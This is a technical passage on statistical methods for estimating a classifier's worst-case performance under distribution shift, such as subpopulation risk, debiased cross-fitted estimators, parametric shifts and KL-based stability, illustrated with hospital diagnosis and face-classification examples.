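W_α never falls as α shrinks, because a smaller α only adds subpopulations. The evaluator can therefore choose a maximum acceptable loss instead of a share and find the *robustness threshold* α\*, the smallest share at which W_α is still acceptable. If the limit is an error rate of 20%, α\* is 0.4 for the classifier, which means it stays within the limit in any deployment where no group becomes more than 2.5 times as common as before. A larger shift can exceed the limit but doesn't always. If the worst group grew from 20%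 to 60% of the population, the overall error rate would be 22% if the remaining 40% had an error rate of 10%, but 18.8% if they had an error rate of 2%.

### How the choice of core attributes changes the answer

At one extreme, Z could be the whole example, including its label. The loss is then fixed once Z is known, so under the 0-1 loss μ(Z) is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. *It begins with a boundary* (2023), a paper on classifiers whose inputs change at random, works out the dual formula for this case. For an error rate e, the expression to minimize consists of straight lines that meet at η = 0 and η = 1, so its minimum is at one of those points. It equals e/α at η = 0 and 1 at η = 1, which gives

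$$W_\alpha=\min\left(1,\frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

For the five-group classifier at α = 0.2, this is 10.4%/0.2, or 52%. The worst fifth of the data contains all the classifier's errors, regardless of group.

As in CVaR training, that figure can't show whether errors are concentrated in one group. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR under the 0-1 loss. But *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out that a classifier with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest average error, because CVaR equals 1 for every classifier whose error rate exceeds α. At α = 0.1, the five-group classifier and one that is wrong 60% of the time both have a CVaR of 1.

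The same problem can occur even when Z leaves out the label. If the input determines the right answer, as with a clear photograph, the classifier is either right or wrong on each input, so taking Z to be the whole input also gives e/α.

At the other extreme, Z can contain too little. Suppose the hospital's records don't distinguish the group with a 30% error rate from the group with a 2% error rate. The combined group has an error rate of 16%, so W_α is at most 16% for every α. The classifier appears to meet the 20% limit on subpopulations of any size, although its error rate is 30% on a fifth of the patients.

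At α = 0.2, the same classifier therefore has a worst-case error rate of 10.4% with no attributes, 16% with the incomplete records, 30% with all five groups and 52% with the whole example. A published value of W_α is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states Z.

Adding attributes can never lower W_α, because the longer list still defines every subpopulation that the shorter one did. Therefore e/α is an upper limit for every choice of Z, and the evaluator can certify it without choosing any attributes. The 12 failures in 1,600 trials discussed earlier gave a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.21% on the average error rate. With the same confidence, no subpopulation that makes up at least 10% of the data has an error rate above 12.1%. This limit is crude but may be enough for a very accurate model.

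### Fitting the conditional risk

In the five-group example the error rates were given. In practice, the evaluator has only one noisy loss per example and estimates μ by regression. In the simplest version, this means splitting the held-out sample into an auxiliary part and a main part. On the auxiliary part, the evaluator fits a function that predicts each example's loss from its attributes, by minimizing

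$$\sum_{i}\big(\ell_i-\mu(Z_i)\big)^2$$

over a class of functions ℋ, such as linear functions, decision trees or neural networks. Squared error suits the purpose because the function that minimizes it over the whole population is the conditional average. The result, μ̂, is a second model that predicts where the first one fails.

The evaluator then applies μ̂ to the m examples of the main part and puts the predictions into the dual formula:

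$$\widehat{W}_\alpha=\inf_\eta\left\{\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i}\big(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta\big)_+ +\eta\right\}.$$

Solving this only requires sorting the predictions and averaging the highest fraction α of them, so it avoids the n² variables that made Duchi and colleagues' training method computationally demanding.

The evaluator splits the sample because a flexible regression can memorize the losses it was fitted to. If they reused those examples, the worst share α would consist of individual errors, and the estimate would move towards e/α.

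Li and colleagues used this *plug-in* estimate in the 2021 conference version of their work and tested it in a simulation with a known answer. Each example had five normally distributed inputs, the first of which was Z. The rule connecting inputs to labels reversed when Z was in its top 5%, so a typical classifier would do badly there. With α = 0.3, the true worst-case loss was 0.647. They drew 40 samples at each of several sizes from 1,000 to 256,000, and the estimates approached the true value as the samples grew. But regression on a single attribute is easy, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method works with many.

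### Correcting the first-order error

Errors in the regression carry over to the plug-in estimate. Regressions often pull extreme values towards the average, which is a serious fault when the evaluator wants to measure the extremes. Suppose μ̂ moves each of the five error rates halfway to the average of 10.4%. The predictions become 6.2%, 7.2%, 8.2%, 10.2% and 20.2%, and the plug-in estimate of W_0.2 is 20.2% instead of 30%.

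The main sample contains the information needed to correct this, because it includes the actual losses. The *debiased* estimator adds the average amount by which those losses exceed the predictions in the selected subpopulation:

$$\hat\omega_\alpha=\widehat{W}_\alpha+\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\hat\tau(Z_i)\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big),\qquad \hat\tau(z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu(z)\ge\hat q\}.$$

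Here q̂ is an estimate of the (1 − α)-quantile of μ̂(Z). The evaluator can compute it from unlabeled examples, which are usually cheap to collect. In the example, a threshold between 10.2% and 20.2% selects the worst group. That group's actual losses average 30%, which is 9.8 points above the predicted 20.2%, so the corrected estimate is 20.2% + 9.8%, or 30%.

If q̂ selects exactly a share α of the main sample, the predictions cancel out, because the first term is the average prediction in the selected subpopulation and the correction replaces it with the average observed loss. The regression therefore only has to identify the worst subpopulation, and the held-out losses measure how poorly the model performs on it.

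The remaining error comes from selecting the wrong examples. If μ̂ is off by at most ε everywhere, it can misplace only examples whose true conditional risk is close to the threshold. When the risks are spread smoothly, the share of such examples is proportional to ε, and so is the change in loss from each misplacement. The bias is therefore of order ε², so halving the regression error cuts it to about a quarter, while the plug-in estimate's bias would only halve.

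The idea comes from causal inference. Jeong and Namkoong's *Robust causal inference under covariate shift via worst-case subpopulation treatment effects* estimates how well a treatment works in the subpopulation where it works worst. Its estimator is likewise insensitive to small errors in the models it fits. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria proposed a different correction for model evaluation, but researchers dispute whether it removes the bias.

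The remaining bias is downward, because the selected subpopulation is one member of 𝒬_α and its true average loss can't exceed W_α. If the regression mistakenly ranked the group at 10% above the group at 30%, the estimate of W_0.2 would be about 10%. Apart from sampling error, a high estimate is therefore good evidence of a real weakness, but a low one may only mean that the regression failed to identify it. This makes the method more dependable for rejecting a model than for approving one. The limit e/α errs upward, so the two together bracket W_α, between 30% and 52% in the example.

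### Cross-fitting and the confidence interval

A single split wastes data, since only the main part contributes losses to the final estimate. *Cross-fitting* uses the whole sample:

1. Divide the n examples into K folds of equal size.
2. For each fold, fit μ̂ and q̂ on the other K − 1 folds.
3. Compute the debiased estimate on the fold left out.
4. Average the K estimates.

Every example then contributes to the final measurement once, and no example's loss is compared with a prediction fitted to it.

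The same pass yields an estimate of the variance,

$$\sigma_\alpha^2=\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\operatorname{Var}\big((\mu(Z)-q)_+\big)+\operatorname{Var}\big(\tau(Z)(\ell-\mu(Z))\big),$$

where τ is the true version of τ̂. The first term reflects chance in which values of Z the sample contains, and the second reflects chance in the losses at those values. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 σ̂/√n. For a certificate only the upper limit matters, so the evaluator can use 1.645 in place of 1.96. For the five-group classifier at α = 0.2, the second term is 0.3 × 0.7/0.2 = 1.05. With 2,000 examples, that term alone puts the upper limit 3.8 points above the estimate.

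### Finding the robustness threshold

The evaluator estimates α\* by finding the smallest α at which the estimated worst-case loss is acceptable. Because the plug-in estimate never rises as α grows, bisection finds this α quickly. Suppose the limit on the five-group classifier's worst-case error rate is 15%. At α = 0.5 the rate is 17.2%, so α\* lies above 0.5. At 0.75 it is 13.1%, so α\* lies below 0.75, and at 0.625 it is 14.9%, so α\* lies below 0.625. The search converges on 0.618, and ten steps locate it to within 0.001.

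Li and colleagues use the plug-in estimate for this search, without the correction, which can make a large difference. With the regression that moves every error rate halfway to the average, the estimated threshold for a 20% limit is 0.204, although the true value is 0.4. The classifier would seem safe on subpopulations about half the size of the smallest ones on which it is actually safe.

They also bound the error in the estimated threshold α̂. Suppose that the error in the plug-in estimate is at most U/α with probability 1 − δ. Then, with the same probability, either α\* is below a floor that the evaluator has chosen, or

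$$\left|\frac{\alpha^*}{\hat\alpha}-1\right|\le\frac{U}{\widehat{\mathbb{E}}\big(\hat\mu(Z)-\hat q\big)_+},$$

where q̂ is the quantile of the fitted risks at the smaller of α̂ and the floor. The denominator measures how far the worst fitted risks rise above that quantile. If the model performs almost equally well everywhere, the denominator is small and the data say little about α\*, since a slight change in the estimated loss moves the threshold a long way.

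An evaluator who wants a certificate can instead use upper confidence bounds on W_α, each wrong with probability at most δ. The evaluator fixes a list of shares in advance, checks them in descending order from α = 1, and stops at the first whose upper bound exceeds the limit. The last share to pass is a valid answer with confidence at least 1 − δ. The evaluator can certify too small a share only if the largest listed share at which the model truly fails passes the check, which requires the bound for that share to be wrong.

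### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The confidence interval rests on a central limit theorem. As the sample grows,

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\omega_\alpha-W_\alpha)\;\to\;N(0,\sigma_\alpha^2),$$

so the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), the usual rate for an average, even though μ̂ converges more slowly. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The losses have finite variance, and their variance at each value of Z is bounded.
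- The largest error of μ̂ at any value of Z shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), and so does the error of q̂.
- The conditional risks have a positive density at the quantile, meaning that they are spread smoothly there and not bunched at a few values.

The five-group example violates the last condition because its conditional risk takes only five values. This matters little, since with a few large groups an evaluator can count the errors in each and use exact bounds. The condition on μ̂ is more restrictive. For a function of d attributes with s derivatives, the best rate that any regression method can guarantee is about n^(−s/(2s+d)), which is faster than n^(−1/3) only if s is greater than d. With ten attributes, μ would need more than ten derivatives, unless it has a simpler structure, such as depending on only two or three of the attributes. The method therefore avoids the n^(−1/d) rate of robust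 training only where the conditional risk is easy to learn.

A central limit theorem also describes the limit of ever larger samples and doesn't bound the error at any particular n. Li and colleagues therefore prove two bounds for finite samples. Both assume that losses lie between 0 and some maximum B, and neither requires ℋ to contain the true μ. Let μ̄ be the best approximation to μ in ℋ. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the estimate from one fold satisfies

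$$|W_\alpha-\hat\omega_{\alpha,k}|\le\frac{CB}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{r^*}+\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\lVert\bar\mu-\mu\rVert_{L^2}.$$

The quantity r\* measures the complexity of ℋ through its *localized Rademacher complexity*, roughly how well functions close to μ̄ can fit random noise. For simple classes, r\* is about v log(n/v)/n, where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many distinct patterns the class can produce. A richer class approximates μ better but has a larger r\*. For a deep network, r\* is so large that the bound is vacuous.

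The other bound replaces complexity with a measured quantity. Let Δ(μ) be the mean squared error of a function μ in predicting the losses on the fold left out. Then, again with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

$$|W_\alpha-\hat\omega_{\alpha,k}|\le\frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\big[\Delta(\hat\mu)-\Delta(\bar\mu)\big]_+}+\lVert\bar\mu-\mu\rVert_{L^2}+CB\Big(\frac{2K\log(2/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right).$$

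Li and colleagues call the bound dimension-free because the number of attributes and the size of ℋ don't appear in it. The bound depends instead on how well the fitted regression predicts new losses compared with the best function in its class. A large network that predicts them well has a small first term.

Both results are hard to turn into a number because they contain an unspecified constant C, which an evaluator would have to work out from the proof, and the distance between μ̄ and μ, which nobody can observe. The last term of the dimension-free bound is also large, even with C = 1 and B = 1. For K = 2, 95% confidence, α = 0.2 and 10,000 examples, it is 2.1, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 30 billion examples.

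The first term depends on μ̄, which is unknown, so Li and colleagues suggest replacing Δ(μ̄) with the smallest error that any function in ℋ achieves on the fold. But a large network can fit the fold perfectly, which makes that error zero, and the term then includes all the chance variation in the losses. For the five-group classifier, this adds about 2.9 to the bound at α = 0.2, even if μ̂ is exactly right.

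The finite-sample theorems are therefore more useful as evidence that the method converges than for producing certificates. An evaluator who needs a number will normally use the interval from the central limit theorem, which is approximate and depends on a good regression. Li and colleagues also extend the finite-sample results to some unbounded losses, provided very large values are rare, but this extension requires ℋ to contain the true μ.

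### Why small subpopulations need much more data

Each of these results gets worse as α shrinks. In the central limit theorem, the variance grows roughly as 1/α when losses are bounded, because only about αn examples fall into the selected subpopulation. With 2,000 examples and a 30% error rate in the worst subpopulation, chance variation in the losses puts the upper limit 3.8 points above the estimate at α = 0.2 and 16.9 points above it at α = 0.01. Reducing the margin to 3.8 points at α = 0.01 takes 40,000 examples.

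The finite-sample bounds loosen faster as α shrinks. The error in the complexity bound scales as 1/(α√n), so keeping it constant requires n to grow as 1/α². The corresponding term in the dimension-free bound scales as 1/(αn^(1/4)), so n must grow as 1/α⁴. Going from subpopulations of 20% to 2% therefore requires 10 times as many examples by the central limit theorem, 100 times by the complexity bound and 10,000 times by the dimension-free bound. The regression also needs enough examples from the small subpopulation to detect it.

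Li and colleagues conjecture that the difficulty at small α is fundamental. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves a similar result for training. For any algorithm that uses CVaR to pick a model from a set of candidates, there is a distribution on which its choice can fall short of the best candidate by at least an amount proportional to 1/α. This supports the conjecture but doesn't settle it, because the proof is about choosing among models and the conjecture is about evaluating a single model.

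### Combining several subpopulation sizes

An evaluator who doesn't want to commit to one value of α can take a weighted average of W_α over several values. For example, weighting the average error rate and W_0.4 equally gives the five-group classifier a score of 15.2%. A more cautious evaluator can take the highest score over a set of such weightings.

Li and colleagues show that every score built in this way is a *coherent risk measure*, a concept well known in finance. A coherent risk measure turns an uncertain loss into a single number and satisfies four conditions. Higher losses never lower the number, adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the number, and doubling every loss doubles the number. The fourth condition is that the measure of a weighted average of two losses is never higher than the same weighted average of their measures. Li and colleagues also show that,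 if no single value of Z has positive probability, every coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of the conditional risks and meets a technical continuity condition is a score of this kind.

Coherent measures are also worst cases over sets of distributions, so the result covers many uncertainty sets besides 𝒬_α. One such set limits the mean square of the weights L(Z) to 1/α² instead of limiting each weight to 1/α. At α = 0.5, this lets the worst of the five groups grow from 20% to about 89% of the population, and the worst-case error rate is 27.7%. Under W_0.5, the group can grow only to 40%, and the worst-case error rate is 17.2%.

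The equivalence does not cover sets that treat some values of Z differently from others. For example, an evaluator may know that a hospital's share of elderly patients could triple while its share of children will hardly change. No combination of subpopulation sizes can express this, because W_α depends on how high the conditional risks are, not on which patients have them.

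## How does an evaluator choose which shifts to test?

The worst-case subpopulation performance W_α covers every subpopulation of share α or more, including many that will never occur. Evaluators usually know more about which shifts to expect. For example, when a hospital network installs a diagnostic model at a new site, the patients may be much the same while the doctors order laboratory tests more often. Yu and colleagues argue that evaluators must make some assumption about the type and size of the shift. No model can perform well on test data that are nothing like its training data, and it is hard for one model to perform well even under all reasonable shifts.

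An evaluator can build knowledge about the shift into the uncertainty set by restricting which variables change or by describing the change with a few parameters. An evaluator who can't say how large the shift will be can instead ask how large it would have to be to do harm.

### Changing a decision but not the patients

Many diagnostic models use the fact that a doctor ordered a test, as well as its result. Doctors order tests when they suspect a disease, so the order is evidence of the disease. That evidence is weaker at a hospital that tests almost everyone, even if its patients are the same.

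Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, isolate changes of this kind. The evaluator sorts the variables into three sets:

- F keeps its distribution. Here it could be age, medical history and whether the patient has the disease.
- M may change for given values of F. Here it is whether the doctor orders the test.
- V is everything else, such as the test result, and depends on M and F in the same way as before.

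The data distribution is then the product P(F) P(M|F) P(V|M,F), and only the middle factor changes. With μ(M,F) for the conditional risk, the worst case is

$$R_\alpha=\sup_{0\le h\le 1}\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(M,F)\,\mu(M,F)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(M,F)\mid F\big]=\alpha .$$

The function h gives the fraction of each kind of patient that the subpopulation includes. The constraint requires the subpopulation to include the same fraction α of patients at every value of F, so the distribution of F can't change. If F is empty, R_α equals W_α with M as the core attributes.

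Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients are sick, and that the model makes the following errors:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, not tested | 81% | 2% |
| Healthy, tested | 9% | 20% |
| Sick, tested | 8% | 10% |
| Sick, not tested | 2% | 40% |

The average error rate is 5.0%, and 10% of the patients are sick. If all four shares can change, W_0.2 is 17.1%, but half the patients in that worst subpopulation are sick. If only the test orders can change, the share of sick patients stays at 10% and W_0.2 is 13.9%. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw the same effect with a real diagnostic model. The worst-case age distribution differed substantially from the observed one when they let all the inputs shift, but not when they let only the test orders shift.

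To calculate R_α, the evaluator uses a version of the dual formula in which the threshold η depends on F:

$$R_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\mu(M,F)-\eta(F)\big)_+ +\eta(F)\right].$$

Here η(F) is the (1 − α)-quantile of the conditional risk among patients with the same F. The evaluator estimates it by quantile regression, which predicts a quantile where ordinary regression predicts an average. With cross-fitting, the estimate is

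$$\widehat R_\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}(\hat\mu_i-\hat\eta_i)_+ +\hat\eta_i+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu_i\ge\hat\eta_i\}\,(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)\right].$$

With a yes-or-no variable such as a test order, the conditional risk takes only two values for a given F, but the theory requires a smooth spread around the quantile. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore add a random number between 0 and ε to each fitted risk, which breaks ties and changes the worst case by at most ε. They set ε to 0.00001.

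The choice of F determines whether the result describes a real change of policy. If doctors order more tests for feverish patients and F omits fever, a subpopulation with more tests also contains more feverish patients, so the evaluator measures the combined effect of new ordering habits and a different mix of patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that R_α describes a change of policy if F contains every variable that the decision doesn't affect and no unrecorded variable influences several of the recorded ones.

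### Is the estimator debiased?

Subbaswamy and colleagues claim that small errors in μ̂ and η̂ have only a second-order effect on the estimate, a property called *Neyman orthogonality*. But Li and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, the proof is incorrect and the estimator "does not appear debiased".

The two groups disagree about how to estimate the threshold η. Li and colleagues minimize the dual formula over η on the main sample, while Subbaswamy and colleagues fit η̂ on the other folds and insert it into the formula. Li and colleagues say that this makes η̂ a second source of error, which needs its own correction. They also object that Subbaswamy and colleagues' proof cites Danskin's theorem, which gives the derivative of an optimized quantity, although the formula contains no optimization once η̂ is inserted.

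A direct comparison suggests that the estimator is debiased after all. Take the case where F is empty, and give both estimators the same μ̂ and the same threshold for selecting the worst subpopulation. Their correction terms are then identical, and on each fold they differ only by

$$\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}\widehat{\mathbb E}(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+ +\hat\eta\right]-\min_{\eta}\left[\frac{1}{\alpha}\widehat{\mathbb E}(\hat\mu-\eta)_+ +\eta\right].$$

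This bias is the height of a curve at η̂ above its lowest point. A smooth curve is flat at its minimum, so the bias is proportional to the square of the error in η̂. For example, if the conditional risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and α is 0.5, the right threshold is 0.5 and W_α is 0.75. A threshold of 0.6 gives 0.76, a bias of 0.01, and a threshold of 0.55 gives 0.7525, a bias of 0.0025, so halving the error cuts the bias to a quarter. If Li and colleagues' estimator is debiased, the other one is too.

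One step in the proof is wrong because it differentiates the indicator 1{μ ≥ η} as though it changed linearly. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the indicator multiplies ℓ − μ, which averages zero when μ is correct. The same reasoning applies at each value of F when F isn't empty, although η̂ is then a function and harder to fit accurately.

Subbaswamy and colleagues acknowledge a more practical weakness. The regression can smooth over a small region of high loss and make the estimate too low. The estimator of W_α has the same weakness.

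### Describing the shift with parameters

A conditional shift can still be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which half the patients are sick and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. A model that uses whether a test was ordered and its result is 75% accurate. For any subpopulation share α below 0.27, the worst conditional subpopulation is one where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, which could not happen in a real hospital. An evaluator who measures accuracy on the worst 20% would therefore report 16%.

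Larger values of α don't fully solve the problem. At α = 0.5, the testing rate can rise to 54% for healthy patients and fall to 46% for sick ones, so the healthy can still be more likely to have the test. This happens because the limit of 1/α applies to the healthy and the sick separately, so one rate can rise while the other falls.

Thams and colleagues instead describe the shift by a formula with a parameter δ. If O = 1 means that the doctor orders the test, A is age and Y is 1 for sick patients, the shifted distribution satisfies

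$$\log\frac{P_\delta(O=1\mid A,Y)}{P_\delta(O=0\mid A,Y)}=\log\frac{P(O=1\mid A,Y)}{P(O=0\mid A,Y)}+\delta_0+\delta_1Y .$$

The left side is the log-odds that a patient is tested. The parameter δ₀ shifts the log-odds for every patient, and δ₁ adds a further shift for sick patients. With δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = 0, the testing rate rises from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. The uncertainty set contains every δ of length at most λ. The evaluator can shift several variables at once in this way. These variables can be yes-or-no, categorical, or continuous with a suitable distribution, such as the normal.

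For one value of δ, the evaluator can estimate the new average loss by *reweighting*, also called importance sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]=\mathbb{E}[w_\delta\,\ell]\approx\frac1n\sum_i w_{\delta,i}\,\ell_i,\qquad w_\delta=\frac{P_\delta}{P}.$$

When the testing rate for healthy patients rises from 27% to 50%, each tested healthy patient gets a weight of 0.50/0.27, or about 1.85, and each untested one gets about 0.68.

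Reweighting can be very noisy when a continuous variable shifts. If X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its mean moves to 3, examples near X = 3 get a weight of about 90 and examples near 0 get a weight of about 0.01. Only about one example in 740 lies above 3, so a few of these examples determine the estimate. The worst δ is also hard to find, because the reweighted loss can have many local maxima.

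For small shifts, Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a second-order Taylor approximation around the original data:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

The evaluator can estimate the gradient g and the matrix H from the original data without any weights. If only δ₀ changes, they are

$$g=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}(\ell,O\mid A,Y)\big],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}\big(\ell,(O-p)^2\mid A,Y\big)\big],$$

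where p is the current testing rate for patients with that age and disease status. The gradient is positive if tested patients tend to have higher losses than otherwise similar untested ones, since more testing then raises the average loss. Finding the highest value of a quadratic among all δ of length at most λ is a well-studied problem that a computer can solve quickly, even when the quadratic has several peaks.

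Thams and colleagues work out the variance of both estimates for the simple case where the loss equals X. The figures below follow from their formulas and should be divided by n:

| Shift in the mean of X | Reweighting | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| 2 standard deviations | 924 | 81 |
| 3 standard deviations | 299,805 | 350 |

However, the approximation becomes inaccurate for large shifts. In the table of four patient groups above, raising the log-odds of testing healthy patients by 1 increases the overall error rate from 5.0% to 7.2%, and the approximation gives 7.1%. Raising them by 5 increases the error rate to 18.7%, but the approximation gives 26.9% because the quadratic keeps rising after nearly every healthy patient has been tested. In Thams and colleagues' simulation of test ordering, reweighting stayed close to the truth for large shifts, while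 the approximation became less accurate. Reweighting is therefore the better choice for yes-or-no variables, at least once the evaluator has chosen a shift.

The approximation error also has a bound, but that bound depends on how the loss behaves under the shifted distributions, so the approximate worst case is an estimate rather than a certificate.

### An experiment with generated faces

To check the approximation, Thams and colleagues needed data on which they could measure the true effect of a shift. They trained an image generator on the CelebA photographs to produce faces with chosen attributes, such as baldness, glasses or lipstick. They then fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained ResNet-50 to classify the generated faces as male or female, and it reached 91.2% accuracy.

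The shift had 31 parameters, which changed the log-odds of eight attributes for people of different ages and sexes, and a maximum length of λ = 2. The researchers drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 images, searched each for the worst shift with both methods, and generated new images to measure the true accuracy under the shifts they found. The averages were:

| Search method | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Time per search |
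|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order approximation | 86.3% | 87.4% | 0.01 seconds |
| Reweighting | 82.1% | 88.9% | 2.14 seconds |

The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs. Reweighting found milder shifts and greatly overestimated their harm. Yet reweighting also gave 86.3% when it was used only to evaluate the shifts that the approximation had found. This suggests that the error came from the search. A search for the highest estimated loss tends to end up at a value of δ where noise has inflated the estimate.

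The parameters also make the worst shift easy to describe. In a typical run, baldness rose from 4.7% to 10.9% among older women and fell from 37.8% to 21.4% among young men, while lipstick became less common among women. The classifier apparently relied on these attributes. None of 400 random shifts of the same length reduced its accuracy as much. The average drop in accuracy was 23% with λ = 8 and 3.8 points with λ = 2, so the result depends heavily on the permitted length.

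The method requires the evaluator to record the attributes and model how they depend on one another. It can represent a shift toward more bald women, but not a new camera that changes how every face looks, unless camera type is one of the attributes. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case over the wrong shifts can be falsely reassuring.

### The smallest shift that does harm

Both approaches need a limit on the size of the shift, which is often hard to justify. The acceptable loss may be easier to settle. The robustness threshold α\* already turns the question round in this way for subpopulations, and Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, do so for shifts in general. They define the *stability* of a system as the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence at which its average cost reaches a limit y:

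$$I_y=\inf_Q\big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P):\mathbb{E}_Q[R]\ge y\big\}.$$

The cost R can be the loss on one example or the conditional risk given some attributes. Namkoong and colleagues argue that engineers can choose y from past data and knowledge of the field, whereas few people have a sense of what a given KL divergence means. They compare this to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which researchers found convincing partly because only an implausibly strong hidden factor could have explained it away.

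The search over distributions again reduces to one number:

$$I_y=\sup_t\big\{t\,y-\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{tR}]\big\}.$$

The evaluator replaces the expectation with a sample average and searches over t. At the best t, the most harmful distribution weights each example in proportion to e^{tR}.

Which harmful shift is smallest depends on how the evaluator measures size. For the earlier five-group classifier with a limit of 20%, the harmful shift with the smallest KL divergence increases the worst group from 20% to 58% of the population and shrinks the others to between 8% and 14%. Its divergence is 0.36. The subpopulation that determines α\* = 0.4 contains only the two worst groups, in equal parts, and its divergence is 0.92.

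*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) puts the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is e^{−D}, where D is the smallest KL divergence of any shift that brings a statistic to zero. A value near 1 means a tiny shift is enough. For a model, the statistic can be the gap between the acceptable loss and the average loss, which gives the five-group classifier an s-value of 0.70. Based on their experience, Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but they say the threshold should depend on the shifts users expect.

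Anscombe's quartet, a set of four small datasets with nearly identical regression lines, illustrates the idea. The slope has a p-value of 0.002 in each dataset, but its s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The zeros mean that no reweighting of the last two datasets can flatten the line. If only the distribution of the input can change, the first dataset's s-value also drops to 0, while the second's stays at 0.63.

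This restricted version, the *directional* s-value, replaces each observation with its average given the variables that may shift. The 0.70 above is directional, since only the sizes of the groups could change. If the shift can instead give more weight to any set of individual errors, the s-value is 0.96 for every classifier with an average error rate of 10.4%, however it distributes its errors. So the choice of variables matters as much here as it does for W_α.

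An evaluator who sets a high limit y may need far more data. Suppose the losses have tails like those of a gamma distribution with mean m, so very high losses are exponentially rare. Namkoong and colleagues prove that the error of the best possible estimator shrinks as n^(−1/2) if y is at most 2m and as n^(−m/y) otherwise, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a limit of four times the mean, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples instead of four. The 0-1 loss avoids this problem because it is bounded.

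Someone must still judge whether the smallest harmful shift could happen. A divergence of 0.36 won't mean much to a hospital manager, who would do better to consider whether the worst group could nearly triple. Comparing models is easier, because the evaluator only needs to know which one tolerates the larger shift. Namkoong and colleagues describe two models of healthcare use that had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data from 2015 but performed very differently in later years.

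### Counting altered data as well as reweighted data

KL divergence covers only shifts that change how often each example occurs. Measurement errors, rounding and deliberate tampering change the examples themselves. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, count both. For a held-out sample of n examples, their criterion is the lowest value of

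$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\Big[\theta_1\,w_i\,\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert^2+\theta_2\,\big(w_i\log w_i-w_i+1\big)\Big]$$

over altered inputs x′ and non-negative weights w, subject to

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta(x_i'),y_i)\ge r,\qquad \frac1n\sum_i w_i=1 .$$

The first condition requires the average loss to reach the limit r. The labels stay the same. The constants θ₁ and θ₂, which are unrelated to the model θ, set the penalties for altering an input and for changing its weight, respectively. If θ₁ is infinite, no input can change and the criterion reduces to the KL-based measure of stability. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights can't change and the criterion considers only altered inputs.

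When the penalties for reweighting and altering examples are both finite, the most harmful distribution combines moderate amounts of each. Blanchet and colleagues show this on a small two-dimensional problem, where reweighting alone put a lot of weight on a few examples near the decision boundary and alteration alone moved many examples a long way.

The dual problem is again a search for one number, h:

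$$\sup_{h\ge0}\left\{h\,r-\theta_2\log\frac1n\sum_i\exp\!\left(\frac{v_i(h)}{\theta_2}\right)\right\},\qquad v_i(h)=\max_{x}\big\{h\,\ell(\theta(x),y_i)-\theta_1\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2\big\}.$$

The hard part is computing v_i(h), which requires finding the most harmful alteration of each example after accounting for the penalty on that alteration. For a linear classifier with a piecewise linear loss, the whole calculation is a convex program that standard software can solve. For a deep network, the loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find the highest one. Blanchet and colleagues take repeated gradient steps, as developers do in adversarial training, and their procedure converges to the right answer only if these steps come close to the true maximum. Otherwise, the computed v_i(h) is too low and the criterion too high, so the network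 looks more stable than it is.

Their experiments used small models. In one, they trained networks with 16 hidden units on data from 2,000 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Adversarial training and tilted ERM, which gives more weight to examples with high losses, both produced markedly more stable networks than ordinary training. Adversarial training did better than tilted ERM when altering inputs carried a small penalty, but worse when reweighting examples did. An evaluator who tested only one kind of shift could therefore choose a model that is less stable under the other.

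Blanchet and colleagues also let only one input change at a time. The five inputs to which the ordinary network was most sensitive included an indicator for American Indian race. The network's accuracy was 72% in the worst racial group, compared with 82% overall. Adversarial training that perturbed only the American Indian indicator markedly improved the worst group's accuracy.

### Choosing Z, α and δ in practice

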